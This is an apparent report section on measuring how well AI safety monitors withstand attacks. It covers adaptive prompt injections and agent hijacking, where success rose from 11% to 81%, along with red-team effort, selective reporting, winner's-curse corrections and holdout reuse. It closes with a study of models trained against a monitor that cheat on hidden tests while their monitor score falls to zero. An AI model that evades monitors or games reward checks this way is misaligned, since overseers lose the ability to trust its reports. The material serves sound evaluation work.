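In theory, the best possible attacker at each level of the table does at least as well as the best one at any level above it, because an attacker can ignore extra information. A monitor that withstands a strong test by attackers with full knowledge should therefore also withstand outside users who put in the same effort. A test with outside users doesn't show whether the monitor would withstand attackers who know more.

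Results from fixed public attacks are the least informative. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will read). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. NIST likewise notes the field's history of publishing defences that pass weak tests and then fail against stronger attacks.

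Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors that screen text for attacks, so they count as monitors here. The automated attack received each detector's score as well as its verdict. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the other. These figures belong at the fourth level of the table. They apply directly to attackers who can obtain scores, perhaps by running a public detector themselves, and less directly to users of a service that returns only a verdict.

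Attacks on MELON, another of the 12 defences, show how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON looks for injected instructions by running an agent twice and comparing its actions. An automated attack with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack full knowledge of how MELON works, its success rate rose to 95%.

The levels rank attackers by the information they receive, not by skill. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, whereas participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time with only limited feedback. More than 500 people took part, so the human result describes the best of many attackers, not a typical one. Still, an evaluator who gives scores to a weak automated attack may learn less than one who shows only flags to skilled people.

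A short statement is often enough to place a test on the scale. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests attacks on language models that act as judges. It states that its attacker doesn't have full knowledge of the defence and doesn't adapt later turns to earlier responses in a conversation. Readers then know not to apply its results to attackers with either ability.

### From 11% to 81% in one test

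The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much adapting an attack to a particular model can change the result. It studied agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website to make an AI agent carry out a harmful task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, a public framework with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking). Each scenario combines an ordinary task from the user with a harmful one from the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

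The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace. They then tried the attacks on Workspace tasks that they hadn't used for development. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

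This result is convincing because the team tested the attacks on tasks it had not used to develop them. Otherwise, the 81% might have reflected details of the development tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so real attackers might not need to know much about the setting. But the team split the data by user task, so the result is stronger evidence about new user tasks than about new harmful goals.

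An attacker using the old attack would need about 14 attempts to reach an 81% chance of success, according to the independence formula. The new attack succeeded 81% of the time on a single attempt. Even a careful projection of S(n) from the old attack would have badly underestimated the risk from one adapted attempt. In a separate test, success rates also rose when CAISI repeated each attack.

The percentages are specific to a 2024 model, so they shouldn't serve as an estimate for current agents. They also measure what the agent did, with no separate monitor to flag it. More recently, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models, with at least one success against each model. People found far more successful attacks against some models than others. Attacks that worked on the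 more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A public collection of attacks developed against weak systems is therefore a poor test of a strong one.

No standard correction turns a static result into an adaptive one. CAISI found a gap of 70 percentage points between the two. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences, then averaged their success rates across the defences. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of about 20 points. On another, the gap was 11.5 points.

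### Effort and the best possible attacker

No test covers the best possible attacker, so someone could object that adaptive testing only replaces one arbitrary number with another. Nasr and colleagues accept that limit and think an evaluation can't prove that a defence is robust. In their view, the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break the defence and fail.

The testers' success rate is still useful as a lower bound on risk. If testers succeed 30% of the time, attackers with at least the same access, skill and effort could do at least as well, because they could do what the testers did. This holds, within sampling error, if the testers' successes are real. The bound doesn't apply to attackers with less access, skill or effort. For example, if testers who know everything about a defence succeed 95% of the time, we can't infer how often a customer who sees only the monitor's flags could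 succeed.

The true risk may be far above the bound. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests, including MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached 95%, 71% and 96% against the same three. Both studies used adaptive attacks, but on different models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of monitors for AI agents depended strongly on how the evaluators chose the simulated attacker (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*).

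If the testers never succeed, the lower bound is zero, which would hold for any monitor. The result is informative only if the report also states how much effort the testers made. Suppose that ten teams each spend 40 hours on a monitor and all fail. If they are a random sample of the attackers that the operator worries about, another such team has at most a 26% chance of succeeding within 40 hours, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 teams, all of which fail. Neither limit applies to more skilled teams, or to the same teams given 400 hours.

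UK AISI often reports effort as the time its red team needs. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Computer Weekly, the time to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. If AISI had reported only a 100% success rate for every generation, readers would not have seen this improvement.

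Time is an imprecise measure because it depends on who is testing, what tools they have and how much they learned from earlier models. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, calls it "pretty rough". A single search also gives a poor estimate of the average time. If success is equally likely in every hour of searching, one search that succeeded after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. Evaluators should therefore report several independent searches where they can, including failed ones, along with the testers' experience and the number of attempts and flags.

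Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. An operator also needs to know how much effort it takes to make a defence fail. A monitor that withstands 200 hours of expert effort may be good enough against amateurs but useless against a government. Once someone has found an attack, the next person may be able to copy it in five minutes. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind, state their assumptions, and reassess safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was sufficient at release.

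## Correcting for selective reporting

Like attackers, evaluators may try many times, testing several versions of a monitor, sets of attacks and scoring methods, then reporting one combination. If the results influenced that choice, the reported detection rate can be misleading even when every count behind it is correct.

Psychologists call this problem p-hacking: trying several analyses or stopping points and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used it to "show" that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After a statistical adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The data were real and the statistical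 method was standard, but the researchers had left themselves many choices about what to measure, when to stop collecting data and what to adjust for.

They then simulated studies in which no effect existed, so a test at the 5% level without selective reporting would find a false effect 5% of the time. Adding ten observations per group when the first 20 gave no significant result raised this rate to 7.7%. Choosing between two related outcomes raised it to 9.5%, choosing whether to adjust for gender to 11.7%, and choosing which of three experimental conditions to report to 12.6%. A researcher who did all four would find a false effect 60.7% of the time.

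Selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Gelman and Loken point out that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led them to run a different one. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) describes three psychologists who found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with the analysis fixed in advance. If their first estimate was right, the repeat had a 99% chance of finding a significant result, but its p-value was 0.59. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, warns that treating the problem as cheating reassures honest researchers who also have it.

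### Choices in a monitor evaluation

Most of these freedoms have an equivalent in monitor evaluation, and each can move the result in either direction.

| Choice | How it can raise the detection rate | How it can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Setting it just below the lowest-scoring test attacks | Quoting a threshold too high for the operator to use |
| Attack set | Dropping successful attacks as unrealistic | Keeping only the attacks that worked |
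| Success criterion | Counting a miss only if the answer was complete and usable | Counting every unflagged answer |
| Excluded runs | Removing misses as malformed | Removing flagged runs as technical failures |
| Stopping time | Ending the test after a long series of flags | Ending it right after a miss |

Selective reporting can happen by accident when an evaluator excludes attacks. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 200 attacks. The evaluator reads the 20 missed attacks, finds that eight were garbled, and removes them. The detection rate rises from 90% to 94%. Removing garbled attacks is reasonable, but the evaluator never checked the 180 flagged attacks for the same fault. If 40% of those were garbled too, removing them as well would bring the rate back to 90%.

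Evaluators may not notice some of the choices that shape the attack set. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied the instructions for automated red-teaming and found differences in both the attacks generated and the harms they revealed. An evaluator who rewrites the instructions after a disappointing first round has therefore changed the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists undisclosed choices of this kind as a threat to AI studies, along with publishing only the favourable one of several studies.

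### How far the best result overshoots

Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations of a monitor and tests each on a separate set of 200 attacks. Each configuration has a true detection rate of 90%. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent normal scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best score will therefore average about 94%, even though all 20 configurations are equally good.

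A confidence interval around the best score does not correct for this. The exact 95% interval would exclude the true value of 90% in about 29% of such evaluations. The error also carries over to the success curve, where it overstates how many attempts an attacker needs. At 94% detection, an attacker needs about 11 independent attempts for an even chance of a miss, but at 90% they need only about seven.

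The overshoot grows slowly with the number of configurations. The expected best score is about 92.5% with five configurations and 95% with 100. The overshoot shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so using 800 attacks per configuration would lower the expected best score among 20 configurations to about 92%. The overshoot is also smaller if all configurations face the same attacks and make similar mistakes, because their scores then rise and fall together.

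Economists call this effect the winner's curse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, explain that its size depends on how far apart the best options are relative to the sampling error. If one configuration truly detects 99% of attacks and the others 80%, it will score highest almost every time, so selection hardly biases its score. Developers who fine-tune an already good monitor usually compare nearly equal options, where the bias is largest.

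A red team that reports only its best attack makes the opposite error. If it tries 20 attacks 200 times each, and each attack truly gets past the monitor 10% of the time, the best one will appear to succeed about 14% of the time. A developer and a red team could honestly report miss rates of 6% and 14% when the true rate was 10% in every test. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in league tables, where estimates are too high at the top and too low at the bottom.

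A red team is right to look for its strongest attack, since a real attacker would do the same. But it needs to measure that attack's success rate on data it did not use to choose the attack, as CAISI did in its agent hijacking tests.

### Whether a miss exists and how often it happens

A miss that recurs on fresh runs is a real weakness in the monitor, even if the red team needed 10,000 attempts to find it. The red team can report that the weakness exists without correcting for multiple testing, because an attacker can make 10,000 attempts too. A p-hacked effect is different because it came from chance variation in one sample, so it tends to disappear when someone repeats the study.

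The red team should still report the number of attempts, because it measures the attacker's effort. In psychology, the reason to report it is that a long search casts doubt on the finding.

The claim that a miss exists can still be wrong if the judge mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, or if the team tested a different version of the monitor from the one in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* accounts for such errors with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence changes the odds between two claims. If the checking procedure would wrongly confirm a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by about 100. A clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged if failures are rare enough.

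The same failure can be very weak evidence about the rate. In that paper's example, a model gives a harmful answer to one of 520 prompts, and the question is whether its true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. The failure favours the higher rate by a factor of only 1.5.

Selective reporting can badly distort an estimated rate even when every reported miss is real. Suppose a monitor reads a model's randomly sampled answers, and each of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of getting past it on any run. About ten will succeed on the first run. A team that keeps only those ten could report a 100% success rate, but on fresh runs the same prompts would succeed 1% of the time, like all the others.

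The team can correct for this by rerunning the chosen prompt and excluding the run that led them to choose it. If the prompt gets past the monitor in nine of 20 new runs, its estimated success rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 68%. The team doesn't need to adjust the interval for the other 999 prompts, because the new runs didn't influence the choice. But if the team reruns ten prompts and reports the one with the highest success rate, it has selected again and needs another set of runs for that prompt.

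Stopping at the first miss causes a similar bias. If the first miss comes on attempt N, a team might report a miss rate of 1/N. When the true rate is 1% and attempts are independent, this estimate averages 4.7%, because searches that find a miss early give very high values. A team can get an unbiased estimate by fixing a number of misses, r, of at least two, continuing until it reaches that number, and reporting (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is now the total number of attempts. If r is five and the fifth miss comes on attempt 401, the estimate is 4/400, or 1%.

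### Fixing the plan or testing again

Preregistration means writing down the choices before seeing any results. Simmons and colleagues asked authors to fix their stopping rule in advance, report every condition they tested, and give results with and without any excluded data. For a monitor, the plan should state the threshold, the source of the attacks, the attempt budget, how the judge decides what counts as success, the exclusion rule, and which number will be the headline result.

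Preregistration assumes that the evaluator can foresee the choices, which is hard in red-teaming because its purpose is to find what nobody expected. A sensible compromise is to leave the search for attacks unrestricted and preregister only the final measurement. Preregistration also doesn't make weak attacks stronger.

If it is too late to preregister, the evaluator can do a sensitivity analysis, which means reporting the result under every reasonable choice. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers this method alongside preregistration and stricter significance levels. In the example with garbled attacks, the evaluator would report 90% with all runs included and 94% with the eight runs excluded. Readers can then see that the exclusions account for the difference.

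Sample splitting uses one part of the data to choose what to measure and the rest to measure it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, emphasise that the choice can be as informal as the analyst likes, because ordinary confidence intervals remain valid on the data that played no part in it. An evaluator can look at the first part, follow a hunch and change the plan without describing the process mathematically.

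Above all, the two parts must be independent. If the second part contains rewordings of attacks from the first, a monitor tuned to those attacks will score too well on both, so evaluators should split by scenario or attack family. They also must not go back and choose again after a poor result, because repeated use turns held-out data into development data.

Splitting a fixed data set leaves less data for both the selection and the final estimate. In simulations based on a job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that using only half the data to choose a programme reduced the average benefit of the chosen programme by over 26%, because the smaller sample led to worse choices.

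Monitor evaluators can often avoid much of this problem by running new attacks. In the example with 20 configurations, the developer has already run 4,000 attacks, so testing only the winner on 200 new ones adds 5%. If the winner detects 180 of them, the exact 95% interval is 85% to 94%. The developer has used all the original data to choose the winner, and the estimate has no selection bias. This should be the default when new attacks are available.

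### Correcting the interval

Sometimes nobody can collect more data, for example because the red team has disbanded or the expert time needed is too expensive. In that case, selective inference methods remain valid even when researchers choose which quantity to report after looking at the data.

The simplest correction widens every candidate's interval enough that all of them are probably correct at once, including the interval of whichever candidate wins. For 20 configurations, the Bonferroni correction replaces each 95% interval with a 99.75% interval, which is about 54% wider. In the earlier example, the corrected interval excludes the true rate of 90% in about 1% of evaluations, down from about 29%.

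This works for any way of choosing among the candidates, including an informal one, but the list must include everything the evaluator would have considered reporting. Someone who tried 100 configurations but corrects only for the 20 they remember gets intervals that are too narrow. The method also widens the intervals to account for candidates that never had a chance of being selected. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a refinement called locally simultaneous inference, which corrects only for a subset of likely candidates and often gives narrower intervals.

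A simultaneous guarantee holds on average over all the ways the selection could turn out. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. So an operator who deployed the wrong monitor would also be more likely to have an interval that misses its true detection rate.

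Conditional inference is meant to prevent this. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes controlling the error rate of a test given that the researcher chose to run it. Taylor, Tibshirani and others have developed such methods for several kinds of selection. For a winning score, the calculation has three steps.

1. Note the runner-up's score. The winner must have scored at least this much, or it wouldn't have won.
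2. For each possible true detection rate, take the normal distribution of the winner's score and remove everything below the runner-up's score.
3. Keep the true rates for which the observed score isn't extreme in this truncated distribution.

If the winner is far ahead of the runner-up, the truncation removes almost nothing and the interval is close to the ordinary one. If the two are close, a wide range of true rates could have produced the result.

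Andrews and colleagues offer a hybrid interval. They first compute a very wide simultaneous interval, at 99.5% in their applications, and then do the conditional calculation within it. The hybrid interval can't be wider than the simultaneous one, but its guarantee again holds on average over possible winners. The table shows 95% intervals for a winner that scored 94% among 20 configurations, all using the normal approximation and a standard error of 2.1 points.

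| Method | Runner-up scored 93.5% | Runner-up scored 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% to 98% | 90% to 98% |
| Simultaneous | 88% to 100% | 88% to 100% |
| Conditional | 61% to 97% | 89% to 98% |
| Hybrid | 86% to 97% | 89% to 98% |

In the close race, the conditional method's central estimate is 88%, six points below the observed score. The lower limit is as low as 61% because, after allowing for selection, the data contain little information about how bad the monitor might be. It is not evidence that the monitor is that bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that conditional intervals can become infinitely long when the best options are close. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) tries to solve this by adding randomness to the selection, which leaves more information for the interval but means that the highest scorer won't always win.

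Statisticians disagree about which guarantee is better. Neufeld and colleagues prefer the conditional one because people act on the particular winner they chose. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a specific reason to require more. A monitor's operator deploys one particular winner, which favours the conditional view, but the conditional interval of 61% to 97% is too wide to help the operator decide whether to deploy it. A fresh test of the winner gives the conditional guarantee with an interval of ordinary width, so the hybrid is best kept for when a fresh test is impossible.

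Conditional methods also require a written selection rule, such as "deploy the highest scorer", so they don't apply when someone reads the transcripts and picks whichever seems best. *Inferactive data analysis* (Bi, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to several rounds of exploration, provided the analyst declares every step. Each step uses up information, so an analyst who tries many techniques will generally get weaker results than an expert who goes straight to the right one, even if both end up with the same hypothesis.

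A correction can also show that selection doesn't explain a disappointing result. Andrews and colleagues studied a job-training trial that covered 13 sites in the United States. At one site, participants' earnings rose by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy the programme at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. The successful site was so far ahead in the original trial that the conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3, so something else must have differed between the sites. Likewise, if a monitor that won by a wide margin does badly in use, the evaluator should look for a change in the attacks before attributing the result to selection.

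### Red-teaming without a fixed end

Red-teamers often continue until they find something or run out of money, and a developer may extend a test until the result looks good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values assume that the stopping point doesn't depend on the results. Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers who started with ten observations per group and checked for significance each time they added one to each group, giving up at 50. The simulated researchers found a false effect 22% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that researchers who test this way with no upper limit would eventually find one every time.

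Always-valid tests let people check results as often as they like and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The tester starts with $1 and bets everything on each new result. If the null is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality (1939), so a tester who reaches $20 can reject the null at the 5% level.

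Suppose a developer claims that no attempt has more than a 1% chance of getting past its monitor. The red team starts with $1 and bets that the miss rate is 5%. Each miss multiplies its money by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each flag multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At a true rate of 1%, these gains and losses cancel on average. After three misses in 40 attempts, the team has 5³ × 0.96³⁷, or about $27, and can reject the claim. If the three misses had taken 60 attempts, it would have only $12, too little to reject the claim, but it could keep testing.

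This test even allows the team to choose each attempt based on earlier answers. If every attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, no strategy makes the bet profitable on average. Zhou and colleagues use the same principle to audit AI systems for groups of inputs on which performance falls below a set standard. In their experiments, they sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

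A developer can bet the other way to show that the miss rate is below 1%. If it bets on a rate of 0.2%, each flag increases its money by about 0.8% and each miss reduces it by 80%. It reaches $20 after 373 flags without a miss, while a test of fixed size would need 299. The extra 74 attempts let the developer continue after a miss, though each miss adds about 200 flags to the total needed. The attempts must be independent random draws from a stated population of attacks. When several attempts share a scenario, the developer should therefore update the bet once per scenario, much as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) updates its tests once per cluster of related data.

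If the red team chooses the attempts, the developer's bet proves little. Reaching $20 would be evidence that some of the team's attempts had less than a 1% chance of success, but that could be true of any monitor if a few of the attacks were poor. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a failure if one existed.

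In open-ended testing, developers must also decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a failure unlike any seen so far. The classical Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the share of runs showing a kind of failure that has appeared only once. If 1,000 runs include four such failures, the estimate is 0.4%. This estimate doesn't account for repeated checking, whereas Li and colleagues' limit holds at every point in the test, so a developer can stop as soon as the limit falls below a chosen value.

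On real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than one based on Good and Turing's estimate, even when the Good-Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checks. The basic method assumes that test runs are random draws from the tasks the system will face in use, though an extension allows for known differences. The method suits a company that monitors its own agents and wants to know whether it has seen most of the ways a harmful run can go unflagged. The limit doesn't apply to someone who deliberately looks for a miss, because they don't draw tasks at random.

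## Reusing one attack set to improve and test a monitor

A developer tests a monitor on 10,000 attacks, finds 100 misses, adjusts the monitor until it catches them, and tests it again on the same attacks. The detection rate is now 100%, but this result can't show whether the adjustments fixed general weaknesses or only made the monitor recognise those 100 attacks.

Sample splitting solves this problem for one round of changes. But developers usually go through many rounds, and each result on the held-out attacks influences the next version of the monitor. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The simultaneous intervals that correct for choosing among 20 configurations don't correct for this, because they require a complete list of candidates in advance, and here later candidates depend on earlier results.

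### Counting the versions a developer could have built

Suppose first that the developer writes k versions of the monitor before testing any of them on N held-out attacks, which are independent draws from one source. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, says that the measured detection rate is off by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nt²). By the union bound, the rule behind the Bonferroni correction, the chance that any of the k versions is off by more than t is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives a margin of error of

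t = √(ln(40k) / 2N).

With 10,000 attacks, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one version of the monitor and 2.0 for 100 versions. With k versions and N attacks, the margin grows like √(ln(k)/N), so testing a long, fixed list of versions adds little to it.

If the developer learns after each test whether the version passed or failed, and designs the next one accordingly, each test doubles the number of possible next versions. Each answer does the same to the possible next attempts of an attacker who can continue after either a pass or a flag. The developer builds only 100 versions, but the held-out attacks help determine which 100, so the bound has to cover all 2^100 − 1 possible versions. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula makes the margin grow like √(k/N), and for 100 versions it is 6.0 points. The count is valid even if the developer didn't plan all these versions, as long as the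 pass-or-fail results are all the developer learns about the held-out attacks.

More detailed results allow more possible versions. The table shows the margins for 100 versions and 10,000 attacks.

| What the developer learns after each test | Possible versions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all tests are finished | 100 | 2.0 points |
| Pass or fail | about 10^30 | 6.0 points |
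| Detection rate to the nearest whole percent | about 10^198 | 15 points |
| Exact number of misses | about 10^396 | 21 points |

If the developer reads the missed attacks themselves, the number of possible versions is so large that the bound becomes useless.

These are worst cases, but a developer can use up much of the margin without meaning to. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a scientist who tests many weak hypotheses and then combines them into one that looks strong. A developer could do the same with 101 worthless rules that each flag a random half of all cases, harmful or not. The developer checks whether each rule flags more than half of the 10,000 held-out attacks, reverses the rules that don't, and combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined monitor will flag about 53% of the held-out attacks but only 50% of new ones. This three-point error exceeds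 the two-point margin for a fixed list of the same length.

The margins in the table are too wide for a good monitor, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for detection rates near 50%, where sampling error is largest. Chernoff's bound gives narrower ones. If the final version misses 1% of the 10,000 attacks, its true miss rate is at most 1.3% if it was the only version, 1.4% if it was one of 100 on a fixed list, and 2.7% if the developer learned after each test whether the version had passed. At a miss rate of 2.7%, an attacker has a 50% chance of evading the monitor at least once in about 25 independent attempts, compared with 69 attempts at 1%.

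The textbook solution is to use fresh data for every test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that this greatly reduces the data available for each test. Splitting 10,000 attacks into 100 sets of 100 would give a margin of 20 points, much worse than reusing the full set with pass-or-fail results. The paper also describes Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed test set. When the organisers then score the models on unused data, the results often reveal substantial overfitting to the reused set.

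### The reusable holdout

A later paper by the same team, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), proposes a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to a monitor, the program works as follows.

1. The developer divides the attacks at random into a development set, which anyone on the team can study, and a held-out set, which only the program can read. They also choose a tolerance, an amount of noise and an allowance, such as ten.
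2. For each new version, the program measures the detection rate on both sets and compares the difference with the tolerance plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the detection rate on the development set. The developer learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out rate with random noise added and reduces the allowance by one. It also draws new noise for the tolerance.
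5. When the allowance reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. Here the noise hides how much any single attack changes the answers, so a developer can't gradually work out what the held-out set contains and fit the monitor to it.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random features each and split the cases equally into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half, and combined them into a classifier. Over 100 runs, average accuracy was more than 63% on both halves. The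 held-out accuracy was inflated because the analyst had already used that half to choose features.

With the reusable holdout and a tolerance of four percentage points, the reported accuracy was off by at most about that much. In a second experiment, 20 of the features had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier, so the method prevented overfitting without hiding the real signal.

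The formal guarantee is much harder to obtain. In theory, the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out attacks, if few of the versions overfit. But by the formula in the paper's theorem, a developer would need about 55 million held-out attacks to keep 100 answers within five points of the truth at 95% confidence, with an allowance of ten. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. A developer with 10,000 attacks can copy those settings and will probably overfit less, but can't claim the guarantee.

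Counting the possible versions of the monitor gives a usable guarantee with far fewer attacks. If the program reports only whether the two rates agree, and stops after ten disagreements or 100 tests, whichever comes first, the union bound gives a margin of 4.1 points with 10,000 attacks. The paper's second method, SparseValidate, works this way and needs no noise.

### Returning only pass or fail

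The generic holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok is similar, but it limits the number of passes instead of the number of disagreements. The analyst sets aside part of the data without looking at it, explores the rest freely, and submits one hypothesis at a time, learning only whether it passed. The analyst can revise and resubmit until a small, fixed number of hypotheses have passed. With at most s tests and r passes, if a false hypothesis passes any one test with probability p, the chance of accepting a false one is at most s^r × p.

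A developer who needs only one good monitor can stop at the first version that passes. The test's answers then give them no advantage over trying a fixed list of versions, just as identical flags give no advantage to an attacker who stops at the first success. The bound becomes s × p, the ordinary Bonferroni correction, and the margin for 100 versions falls from 6.0 points to 2.0.

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a monitor detects more than 99% of attacks from the source, with at most a 5% chance of confirming this wrongly. With 10,000 independent attacks and a single version, the monitor could miss up to 83 attacks and still pass. If the developer may submit up to 100 versions and stops at the first pass, the limit is 68. Allowing a second pass would lower the limit to 58.

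When a version fails, the developer doesn't learn how close it came to passing. This makes the next version harder to design, but the development set can supply the details. A pass doesn't give a precise detection rate either. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small held-out set to measure the strength of the evidence for whatever passes, and a developer can use such a set to estimate the miss rate.

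### Attacks from other sources

These guarantees cover only new attacks from the same source as the held-out ones, not new kinds of attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues studied caught nearly all prompts altered with known jailbreaks but missed many attacks that another model had rewritten. Even a perfectly managed held-out set of known jailbreaks would not have revealed that weakness. The developer still has to test the monitor against attackers who learn from its outputs.

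Attacks from one source may not be independent either. If 10,000 attacks come from 50 scenarios and the monitor treats all attacks in a scenario alike, N is effectively 50. The margin for 100 fixed versions is then 29 percentage points instead of two. The developer also has to split the attacks by scenario, keeping each scenario's attacks together. Otherwise, the two detection rates could agree even if the monitor had memorised the development set.

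Filtering the attacks can introduce another bias. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, generated artificial records of agents pursuing hidden goals and needed to remove those that did not show this behaviour. They warn that a filter that looks for the same signs as the monitor will discard the cases that both fail to recognise. Suppose a monitor misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a filter wrongly removes 80 of those as harmless but keeps all the others. The measured miss rate falls from 10% to 2.2% (20 of 920). Storf and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the filter the strategy the agent had received, so it only had to check whether the agent had carried it out.

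Real use can reveal kinds of failure that a test set lacks and that no correction for reusing the set would reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored access.

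### Training a model against its monitor

A developer can also keep the monitor fixed and change the model until the flags stop, which is a best-of-n search against their own monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of misbehaving models and never flags a clean one, and the developer discards each flagged model and retrains from the start. If retraining never removes the behaviour and the results are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first 14 models will pass.

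A pass is better evidence that a model is clean if retraining sometimes works. If a fifth of the retrained models are clean, 83% of the models that pass are clean. The number of failures helps show whether retraining works, since about one model in 20 would pass if it never worked and about one in four would pass if it worked a fifth of the time. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the number of failures.

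Using the monitor's score as a training signal weakens the evidence further. Training reinforces any change that lowers the score, whether the model behaves better or misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The 95% detection rate was measured on models without this training, so it may no longer apply. If 50% of misbehaving models now pass instead of 5%, a model that passes has only a 33% chance of being clean.

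Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that models with the same low monitor score can cheat at very different rates. They trained a small language model on programming problems, with a reward for passing a visible test and a penalty based on a monitor's score. A program counted as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. All the monitors had passed a check on earlier outputs. In six runs with two of these monitors, the median score at the end of training was zero, but the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong.

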